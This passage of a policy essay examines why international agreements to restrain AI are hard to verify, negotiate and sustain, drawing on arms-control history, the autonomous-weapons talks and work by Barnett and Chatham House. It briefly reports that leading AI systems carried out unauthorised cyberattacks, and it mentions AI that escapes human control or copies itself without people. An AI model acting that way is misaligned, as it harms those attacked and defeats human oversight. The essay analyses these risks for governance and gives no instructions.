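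Gan also counts only the financial cost of monitoring, while Coe and Vaynman counted only the secrets it would expose. A real agreement would have to deal with both, so the main example is probably too optimistic. The general mechanism depends less on the exact numbers. As long as chips accumulate during a pause and nothing else changes, a secret project will need less and less time. This suggests that an agreement should also limit the number of chips or plan for stricter monitoring later.

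### When partial verification is enough

Verification under past agreements did not catch every violation, and neither Coe and Vaynman's model nor Gan's requires it to, though people who call AI verification impossible often have that standard in mind. But a 32% chance of detection deters only a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes. A government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time, and a rival that thought one undetected violation would be fatal might refuse to sign.

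Partial verification is therefore most useful when a violation must be large to matter, takes a long time, and leaves the other parties able to respond. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change little if each side already has a hundred. A limit on AI would likewise be easier to check if a small breach did not give any party a decisive lead.

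| Agreement on AI | What the parties would have to check | Is partial verification enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents, as the United States and China agreed to do in September 2026 | Very little | Yes, because a missed report leaves neither side more exposed than before |
| Outside testing of the leading companies' models | Known companies and data centres | Yes for those companies, but not for secret projects |
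| A limit on the largest training runs | Chips and large data centres | Probably, while a dangerous system still needs a large data centre |
| A halt to frontier development, including research, for several years | Small hidden clusters, researchers and copied models | Possibly at first, but less so as algorithms improve |
| A ban on military uses of AI | Software inside weapons and command systems | Probably not |
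| Withdrawing a model that is already public | Every copy | No |

The claim that verification is impossible is strongest for the last two agreements and weakest for the limit on large training runs. But that limit could become unenforceable as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls. This trend also makes it harder for governments to restrain AI within their own borders.

Vaynman and Volpe consider some technologies impossible to inspect, and for these they suggest rules about behaviour instead of possession. States might agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, for example, without limiting the AI systems they own. Nobody would need to inspect any code, because the victim would notice the attack, although it might struggle to prove who was responsible. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states could respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards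 may be tolerable for a power cut, but it would be no use against an AI system that escaped human control or helped somebody start a pandemic.

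## Who must consent and who can block

Even an agreement that inspectors could check needs the approval of everyone who can block it. That usually includes more than the governments negotiating it, because each government depends on its parliament, armed forces and companies. Many international bodies also let a single member block a decision that all the others support.

### Approval abroad and approval at home

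In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to get the result accepted at home, either in a formal vote or by the ministries, industries and voters it relies on. Putnam called the agreements that would pass at home a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

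Suppose governments A and B are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's military laboratories. A wants at least four inspections and B wants no more than six. A's senate must also approve the deal.

| Who must approve | What they would accept | What everyone would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Governments A and B only | A: 4 or more; B: 6 or fewer | 4, 5 or 6 |
| A's senate as well, if it wants at least 6 | 6 or more | 6 |
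| A's senate as well, if it wants at least 8 | 8 or more | Nothing |

If the senate insists on eight, there is no deal, although both governments would have accepted four, five or six. If it insists on six, A gets the most inspections that B would have accepted. Putnam took from the economist Thomas Schelling the point that a negotiator with difficult politics at home can get better terms by saying, truthfully, that nothing else would pass. When both sides are in that position, there may be no terms that would pass on both sides.

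Negotiators can also widen a win-set. If A offered to drop a tariff, B might tolerate nine inspections, and eight or nine would then satisfy even the stricter senate. In Putnam's main example, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. In each government, a faction already wanted the promised policy but was too weak to get it through alone, and foreign pressure helped it win.

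Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it means to keep its word but loses the vote at home. Inspections and penalties can deter voluntary defection, but they do much less to help a government that cannot win that vote.

### Consensus, majorities and treaties among the willing

With more countries, the approvals multiply. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any participant formally objects. Suppose 128 states are considering a proposal and each is 99% likely to let it pass. The chance that nobody objects is

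0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28,

or 28%. A two-thirds vote on the same proposal would almost certainly succeed, since on average only one or two states would be against it. In practice, a government that expects to be alone often keeps quiet, so real consensus bodies do better than this. They manage it partly by removing whatever somebody might object to.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, with one vote for each of its 193 members. No single state can stop a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. A third route is for willing states to write their own treaty. Governments have used the first two routes for autonomous weapons and have been threatening to use the third.

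### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. The operator who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person still decides when to fire. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Governments disagree about whether these weapons also need specific prohibitions, and whether those should be binding.

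Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally for three years before a formal group of government experts took over. The group's most recent task was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, so it could write rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

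The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but reaching consensus required concessions. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused both countries and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

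Meanwhile, supporters of new rules took the issue to the General Assembly, where they have won the vote every year by a huge margin. The First Committee in the table below is the Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every member state.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
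| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The first row comes from a United Nations press release. The 2024 count comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the list of opponents comes from Human Rights Watch (2024). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the 2025 vote. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution in the First Committee.

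Support for the resolutions barely changed as their texts became more demanding. The 2023 resolution mainly asked for governments' views and a report, the 2025 one looked ahead to negotiations, and the 2026 one called for them. China abstained in 2024 and 2025. The United States neither opposed nor abstained in 2024, but voted against in 2025.

The convention's review conference, held every five years, was the chance to turn those votes into a mandate. It ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", the chair explained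 in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument, again by consensus, and to recommend whether it should be binding. Their previous mandate was to write only elements of an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

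Russia may not have been the only obstacle to a treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian, according to RBC-Ukraine, that the Russian delegation stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. But in the same account, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, and some delegates argued that existing law was enough. Apart from Turkey, which abstained, none of these six had opposed or abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution. Under a consensus rule, states that share an objection can leave it to the one that minds the bad publicity least. If Russia had given way, another government might have had to object openly, and it is hard to know whether any would have.

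### What a majority can do without the military powers

The majority could leave. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Dutch chair of the expert talks had warned in March that some countries might pursue a "breakaway treaty" if the convention failed to agree. Countries have done this before with landmines. In 1996, after the convention produced only partial restrictions, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately, and they signed it in December 1997. More than 160 states joined, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The convention has not restricted a new type of weapon for about 30 years.

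So a majority can quickly write binding law for its own members. It can also make a weapon disreputable, which affects what banks will finance and what allies will allow on their territory. None of this required the United States, Russia or China, which never joined the landmine ban.

But the majority could not stop those three from keeping mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the treaty because they fear an attack by Russia, which never gave up its own. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably meet this difficulty sooner. Mines are cheap, and many of the armies and rebel groups that laid them were small, so a treaty without the great powers still covered much of the problem. The most advanced autonomous weapons are likely to come from states that would stay outside the ban. A member facing one of those states would have to trust that its own restraint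 did not put it at a disadvantage.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. A majority of states adopted a treaty banning them in 2017, and 74 had become parties by October 2025. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). In the conference's appeal, 75 countries urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about building AI into nuclear command systems.

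The General Assembly had made a similar demand in December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although in 2022 they had jointly promised to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They must therefore have objected to something other than the central idea, perhaps to other wording or to other countries telling them what to do with their arsenals. The vote added nothing to what the three had already promised voluntarily.

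### Drezner's argument about large markets

In economic regulation, power depends more on market size than on military strength. In *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner restates a theory he first published in 2007. He defines great powers as jurisdictions whose markets are so large that they make rules that others follow. A multinational company wants to sell in such a market and would rather follow one set of rules than many, so it tends to adopt the largest market's rules everywhere and lobby other jurisdictions to do the same.

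The outcome depends on whether these powers agree. If they do, and smaller states don't mind, global rules work. If smaller states resist, the powers set the standard in a club and then persuade or coerce the rest. This is how the G7, a group of rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force and spread strict rules against money laundering. If the powers disagree, they may still bargain over a common standard. But sometimes each would lose more by changing its own rules than it would gain from a common one. For example, no country will rewire its buildings just so that travellers don't need plug adapters. In such cases Drezner expects "sham" governance, in which states sign token agreements that nobody enforces and the real rules remain national.

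He applied this to the moderation of online content, where American free-speech law, European regulation and Chinese censorship are too far apart for a common agreement. AI policy looks similar. The United States and China both endorsed only AI summit texts that required very little of them, and each decides for itself whether to regulate its companies. The think tank Chatham House explains their resistance to stronger commitments much as Leicht does, and adds that Washington currently prefers to shield its industry from any regulation.

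The European Union fits the theory less well. Its market is among the largest, and it adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024, so by this theory companies should have carried its rules abroad. Chatham House finds that this effect has yet to appear. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow an EU code of practice, but it is non-binding, and many governments that might have copied the law have chosen other approaches. One likely reason is that companies can change or withhold software region by region more easily than they can redesign a car. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in Europe because the rules there were too unpredictable. Another is that some dangers arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, before it has sold anything. Market pressure is better suited to synthetic DNA, whose suppliers depend on American buyers.

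For frontier AI, control of supply may matter more than the number of customers. Chatham House notes that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. The United States also has considerable influence, through its own firms and its allies', over who gets advanced chips. An agreement between the two countries would therefore achieve a lot, and they could probably press most other states into it, as the G7 did with money laundering. Their consent is close to indispensable, at least while few others can build such systems, and it matters far more than anyone else's.

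### What companies can refuse

Governments would sign such an agreement, but companies would have to carry it out. Companies own most of the models and data centres, and Chatham House observes that outside China they make the most important decisions about AI in private. Regulators generally lack the computers and staff to test a leading model themselves, so they rely on what developers report or choose to show them.

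Drezner found the same imbalance in social media. Large platforms pay far better than the state, so they employ most of the people who understand the systems. He cites political science models in which rules move closer to what firms want as an industry becomes more complex. In Putnam's terms, companies are among those whose approval a government needs at home. Companies have used this position in Europe, where France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, worked to weaken the AI law's requirements for general-purpose models.

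None of this gives companies a formal veto. Drezner points to Chinese censors and European competition officials as proof that states can overrule even the largest platforms. The American government has stopped chip makers from selling their best products to China, which has cost the companies billions of dollars. But while a determined government can stop a company from selling something, it is harder to check what the company is doing inside its own data centres without its help. A treaty on frontier AI would depend on such checks, which gives companies the most influence over details such as what counts as a dangerous capability and which test would reveal it.

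### What poorer states and middle powers want

Most governments have no frontier AI companies to restrain. Chatham House reports that many poorer countries prioritize getting computing power, data and infrastructure, and that middle powers (countries with some influence but well behind the leaders) worry about losing access to the best systems. This has made them less interested in strict rules. A country with too few doctors or teachers may see missing out on useful AI as a more immediate loss than a possible catastrophe.

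These countries also have reason to distrust rules that the leaders write. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states and asked all other countries never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the others got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. India considered the bargain discriminatory, refused to join, and later built its own bomb. A cap on the size of AI models could look just as discriminatory to countries that have not yet built any. Offers of computing power or training would compensate them for a real concession, just as the African Group in the pandemic talks wants vaccines in exchange for samples.

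Countries also make a separate demand for a voice in the negotiations. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Even the comparatively open talks on autonomous weapons leave out more than 60 UN members that have not joined the convention. RBC-Ukraine reports that Egypt protested loudly at the exclusion of several of these countries on the last day of the November conference.

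The General Assembly gives every country a vote, but that does not always produce a strong majority. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), one of its committees approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI on 25 November 2026, after the United States and the EU had objected. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, so fewer than half of the countries taking part voted in favour. Several of the countries that lead in AI opposed the draft, so it gives the UN little new influence over how they develop the technology.

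Middle powers do not share a single interest either. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, while Turkey and South Korea, which both export arms, preferred something non-binding. A few middle powers have far more leverage than their size would suggest. Any plan to control AI through chips needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

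### When a new government withdraws consent

Approval at home can also expire. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (a bomb needs about 90%) and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and inspectors would check that it complied.

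President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment that he could make himself. He did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, because he had no prospect of winning the necessary two thirds. Congress gave itself a chance to reject the deal, and 58 of the 100 senators supported a move to do so, two short of the number needed to force a vote. Before the talks had finished, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders to warn that the next president could revoke any such agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

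In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but he objected that those limits would expire and did not cover missiles. The other parties wanted to continue, but the renewed American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, and firms such as the French oil company Total left rather than risk losing access to the American market. Iran therefore lost much of what it had been promised. It began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. One country's withdrawal ruined an agreement among seven, for much the reason Drezner would give.

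A long agreement must survive many elections. The Iran nuclear deal was to run for 15 years, spanning four American presidential elections. If each had a one-in-four chance of producing a president who would leave, the deal's chance of surviving all four would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The other side will value a deal less because of that risk. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which the administration could not give.

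Senate approval would not have prevented withdrawal. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. But winning two thirds of the Senate usually requires support from both parties, and candidates are less likely to campaign on undoing an agreement that both parties backed. Obama's shortcut made the deal possible but also left it easy to abandon. The United States reversed itself in the same way, and more easily, when it changed its vote on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* attributes the shift in US voting at the UN to the change of president.

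### The case for letting states refuse

Diplomats who have experienced years of blocked talks tend to blame the veto. According to a United Nations transcript, New Zealand's delegate told the First Committee that the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, had persistently failed at its job because it requires consensus even on procedure. The delegate added that some states abuse the rule to exclude observers.

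Requiring a country's consent protects it from having to give up a technology, or open its laboratories, because foreigners outvoted it. A two-thirds majority in the General Assembly could in theory come from states with less than a tenth of the world's population. Few people in India or the United States would accept new obligations on that basis, and people in small states would have as much reason to object if votes were weighted by population or wealth. Requiring consent also avoids the need to enforce a rule on a nuclear-armed state against its will, which could be more dangerous than the weapon in question. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed removing the veto over punishments for nuclear violations, and the Soviet Union refused.

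This protection is incomplete for weak states. A small country never has to agree to the Financial Action Task Force's standards, but if it ignores them, foreign banks may stop dealing with it.

Critics have a stronger case where a state uses consensus to control what others do. Russia could keep its right to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons without being able to stop 100 other countries from starting to negotiate one. A body could require consent for obligations but decide its agenda, meetings and observers by majority vote. But a state that can no longer block the talks may leave, and the text would then lose any influence it might have had on that state. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far judged it worth keeping Russia and the United States in the talks, but they will have to decide again when the new mandate expires in 2028.

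## Acting early, acting late and acting after a crisis

A technology keeps changing while governments wait for one another's consent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still change its course cheaply, but they know too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

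Suppose a new technology has a 30% chance of proving harmful. Restricting it now would cost 10 in lost benefits. A government that waits will eventually learn whether the technology is harmful, but restricting it will then cost 40. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so acting now is slightly better. The two choices cost the same when the chance of harm is 10/40, or 25%. A government that puts the chance at 35% should therefore act now, and one that puts it at 15% should wait. Both have reasoned correctly, and neither can prove its estimate while the technology is new.

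### Why rules start weak and then harden

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) uses this kind of disagreement to explain why international rules for technology tend to be weak at first and unambitious later.

When a technology is new, uncertainty and unequal capacity divide states. Governments make different guesses about what the technology does, whether anyone can make it work at scale, and whether it will be profitable. A few countries also have most of the laboratories, factories, patents and expertise. They get most of the benefits and can leave some of the harm to others, so they want rules that let them carry on. Countries without the technology mainly see its risks, or want a share of it. For example, governments with large genetically modified crop industries favour rules that ease exports, while governments without them tend to favour precaution. States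 this divided can agree on little more than declarations and guidelines.

Both divisions shrink over time as research and experience answer many of the open questions and other countries buy, copy or develop the technology. Binding agreements therefore become easier to reach. But by then the technology and its rules have become harder to change because industries, habits and institutions depend on them, a problem known as lock-in. The early guidelines add to lock-in because later negotiators build on them instead of starting again. States end up turning the guidelines into law without changing much of what they require.

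Political scientists define an agreement's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. In Rabitz's account, rules gain legal force over time but little depth.

### Synthetic biology and nuclear power

Rabitz's example of a young technology is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. It includes made-to-order DNA and organisms meant to alter or suppress whole wild populations. The WHO has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed the dual-use risks without prescribing anything. Governments have also passed non-binding decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on conserving species and sharing the benefits of genetic resources, but these decisions mostly repeat existing duties.

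A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research. Countries with little capacity ask for technology, a share of the benefits or protection from the risks. The United States has resisted rules that would weaken its companies' intellectual property or impose burdensome risk assessments. Rabitz sees no lock-in yet, because products are only slowly reaching the market and the industry has not formed a united lobby. Governments would therefore have the most freedom to shape the technology now, although this is also when they are least able to agree on how to do so.

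His example of a mature technology is nuclear power. Four countries built the first power reactors in the 1950s, and 32 countries had reactors in operation by 2024. Uncertainty also fell, though much of what people learned was discouraging. Early ideas for getting rid of nuclear waste, such as firing it into the Sun, proved unworkable, electricity from reactors was expensive, and engineers could not eliminate the risk of an accident. As the theory predicts, governments wrote more binding law over the years, and much of it repeated guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and monitors civilian nuclear power.

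| Subject | Earlier non-binding rules | Later treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting nuclear material from theft | IAEA recommendations, 1970s | Convention of 1980 |
| Helping after an accident | IAEA guidelines, 1984 | Convention of 1986 |
| Reporting an accident | IAEA guidelines, 1985 | Convention of 1986 |
| Safety of power plants | IAEA standards, 1978 | Convention of 1994 |

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety shows that making a treaty legally binding can achieve little by itself. Its provisions on closing unsafe reactors are vague, and its rules on reporting, review and compliance are weak. Rabitz cites the legal scholar Menno Kamminga, who attributes such gaps to the nuclear industry's influence over the rules. Other specialists think effective oversight might require an international regulator, which would break with the practice of leaving safety to each state.

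### How far the theory holds

Rabitz compares these treaties with the ones states would have written without lock-in, which nobody can observe. He acknowledges relying on such counterfactuals, but they leave room for other explanations. A government might refuse to let foreigners regulate its power stations because it values its sovereignty, even if its nuclear industry were small and new. The weak 1994 convention is consistent with both lock-in and concern for sovereignty.

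His own list of nuclear agreements also includes two binding treaties from the technology's early years, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, on liability for nuclear damage. They capped what a plant's operator would have to pay after an accident, which made it easier to invest in reactors. Binding law was evidently possible early on when the countries and companies that owned the technology wanted it.

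Concentrated capacity can also help because a few well-resourced states can create rules that end up benefiting everyone. Rabitz acknowledges a long tradition of research on this, but he thinks it applies less clearly to technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fit that view well. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting when only five states had tested nuclear weapons. Preferences differed, as he would expect, and India stayed out. But the two superpowers had enough influence to get a binding treaty with inspections, which required far more of most members than the later agreements on reactor safety did.

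Lock-in also varies. Industry had used CFCs for about half a century when governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol, a late and substantial change of the kind that is unlikely under the theory. Chemical companies could offer substitutes at a tolerable cost. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country had closed all its reactors by 1990. The cost of replacing a technology therefore seems to matter more than its age. Rabitz expects such variation, and suggests that states could sometimes overcome their early divisions by trading concessions on unrelated issues. His theory describes nuclear safety well, but two cases are too few to show that it applies to technology in general.

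### Why AI does not fit the pattern

AI faces both of the early obstacles. Nobody knows how dangerous it will become, and the United States and China dominate its development. Rabitz's theory suggests that agreement should become easier as the technology matures, but uncertainty about AI may not fall as he describes, because newer systems have raised new questions even as experience with older ones answered some. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) recalls that two years earlier the public knew AI mainly for simple tasks such as research and making images. By December 2026 the leading systems were solving complex problems by themselves and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

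Eight years passed between Chernobyl and the convention on reactor safety. Nuclear power changed slowly enough that the treaty still applied to the reactors its negotiators had in mind. An AI treaty that took eight years would probably apply to systems that none of its drafters had seen.

Governments also change their minds about what is at stake, as they did over the EU's AI Act. Leicht adds that the heads of government who reopened it had little reason to trust compromises that officials had reached with other priorities in mind. He expects the same in international talks, which might focus on deepfakes and copyright at first and on military power by the end. It is difficult to choose the right negotiators when nobody knows whether jobs or national security will end up dominating the talks.

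Lock-in can happen while a technology's effects are still uncertain. Companies are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. If more of the economy comes to rely on AI, governments could face Collingridge's two problems at once, because AI would already be hard to regulate while its harms were still in dispute.

### Losing the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain advanced AI if they later decided they had to. He works at the same institute as Scher and imagines a similar agreement, which would cap the computing power used for training, monitor data centres, track chips and limit research. He lists 15 developments that would make such an agreement harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

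| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need less computing power for training; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can survive and copy themselves without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
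| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; a lack of enforcement |

Three of the four reversible developments are political. A state might accept inspectors after a change of government or a frightening event, but neither would make it possible to recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, ten chips would be enough after about eight years at the slower rate and little more than two at the faster one. He concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open, because a clear warning might arrive too late.

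Barnett and Rabitz disagree about whether agreement gets easier as a technology spreads. Rabitz expects countries with similar capacities to want similar rules. Barnett expects more AI powers to make agreement harder, because there are more parties to satisfy and more chips to find. Much depends on what the agreement is for. If countries are arguing over access to a technology, its spread removes part of the dispute. If they want everyone to agree not to build something, as with limits on frontier AI, each additional capable country is one more that could defect, so waiting for the technology to spread would probably make agreement harder.

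Barnett wants governments to locate AI chips, require new ones to report where they are, develop ways of monitoring their use, and exchange information with rivals. He does not ask governments to halt AI development now. In the earlier example, suppose a government could spend 2 now on such preparations and reduce the later cost of control from 40 to 20.

| Estimated chance of harm | Cost of restricting now | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of preparing, then acting if necessary |
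|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 6 | 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 5 |
| 35% | 10 | 14 | 2 + 0.35 × 20 = 9 |

The two governments disagreed about whether to restrict the technology, but both now prefer to prepare. They would disagree again if preparing cost more than 3.

Some of Barnett's proposals might well be a heavier burden than that for the countries they restrict. He would discourage chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead, and keep chip-making equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections later. Those countries could see this as another bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States could impose much of it alone through export controls, but other countries would then have a strong incentive to make their own chips, which would undo the concentration he wants to preserve.

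### The case for expecting agreement after a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that foresight alone will lead governments to coordinate. They argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only when the harm from doing nothing is too large to ignore, for instance after AI failures freeze financial markets or an autonomous weapon starts a conflict. They do not want a crisis, but they want governments to be ready for one.

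A crisis could help in several ways. It can settle an argument about whether a danger is real. It can let leaders overrule ministries and industries that would normally block them. It also makes holding out for better terms more expensive. In the earlier bargaining example, a state could hold out for D years to get 3 a year instead of 2, and gained if D was less than T/3, where T was the number of years until the benefits ended. If a crisis means that having no agreement costs the state 3 a year instead of nothing, the condition becomes

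3(T − D) − 3D > 2T, which means D < T/6.

With 30 years of benefits at stake, the longest worthwhile delay falls from ten years to five. Five years is still a long time, so a crisis that only makes delay more harmful may not produce a quick agreement.

The financial crisis of 2007–08, one of three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues examine in detail, wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue the banks, and governments then agreed on stricter capital requirements, known as Basel III. They also turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation.

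WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. An independent researcher stopped it by registering an internet address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no international body had the authority or the plans to respond. According to the study, the attack also clarified which targets states should not attack, though governments had begun to develop the relevant UN norms by 2015.

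Covid-19 was far more destructive than either. Governments argued about where it came from, competed for vaccines and largely made their own policies.

| Crisis | Who suffered | Was the cause agreed? | Who was ready to act? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | All major economies | Largely | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Stricter banking rules and a stronger oversight body |
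| WannaCry | Many countries, at random | Yes | National agencies | British reforms, little international change |
| Covid-19 | The whole world | No | The WHO, without enforcement powers | Separate national policies and an unfinished treaty |

From these cases, the study identifies four conditions that favour lasting rules, and the size of the disaster is not one of them. The conditions are a clear and undeniable problem, harm that falls on all major powers alike, experts whose authority people accept, and existing institutions.

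Chernobyl is its other main example. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident two days later, only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. By the end of September, IAEA members had adopted two conventions. One obliges a state to report a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how states request and provide help.

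Wilkinson and colleagues see this as proof that a disaster can break a political deadlock, here one caused by the Cold War. Rabitz sees the same conventions as evidence of how little changed, because they dealt with the aftermath of accidents and did nothing to prevent them. The two readings are compatible. Chernobyl led governments to quickly adopt what the IAEA had already worked out in its 1984 and 1985 guidelines. Rules on prevention, which would have cost their nuclear industries more, were not adopted until 1994 and were weak.

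### Preparing measures in advance

If leaders use whatever proposals are ready, someone has to prepare them in advance. Leicht expects AI agreements to come from last-minute summits where heads of government make the decisions and their usual experts have little time to contribute. He suggests keeping short proposals "in the drawer", written in the language of the relevant policy area, such as labour or security, and designed so that leaders can adopt one part without the rest. He expects many small openings for agreement but cannot predict them, so he prefers many narrow drafts to one comprehensive treaty.

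He takes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of how suddenly incentives can change. Despite its cost, the naval arms race continued for several years after the First World War. It stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more warships. He also admires the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran for addressing only one risk from one country, though the deal did not last.

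Wilkinson and colleagues propose a more formal approach, in which states would negotiate "off-the-shelf" treaties with a fixed core and other parts they could adapt to the crisis. Breaching an agreed red line, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger prepared procedures. They cite as a precedent the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which covers climate-warming substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on the amendment.

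That example shows the value of a draft, but governments adopted the amendment without any sudden disaster. The proposal also asks states to agree at the first drafting stage on their main obligations and, in general terms, on how to manage compliance. If the United States and China could agree on that much for AI, there would be much less deadlock for a crisis to break. Leicht's version avoids this difficulty because researchers can write drafts without governments' agreement, but governments will have invested less in the drafts and may never have read them.

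### Objections to relying on a crisis

Lists of successes make crises seem more likely to produce strong agreements than they are. Suppose eight of the world's ten strongest agreements followed a disaster, and there were 80 comparable disasters in the same period. A researcher who started from the agreements would find a disaster behind 80% of them, yet only 10% of the disasters would have led to a strong agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this error by including one failure, Covid-19, and mentioning another, climate change. But they derived four conditions from a few cases that differ in many ways, so they cannot tell which conditions mattered.

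The Fukushima disaster of 2011 is a closer comparison, because it involved the same technology and the same international agency as Chernobyl. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to impose stricter requirements on reactors. In 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

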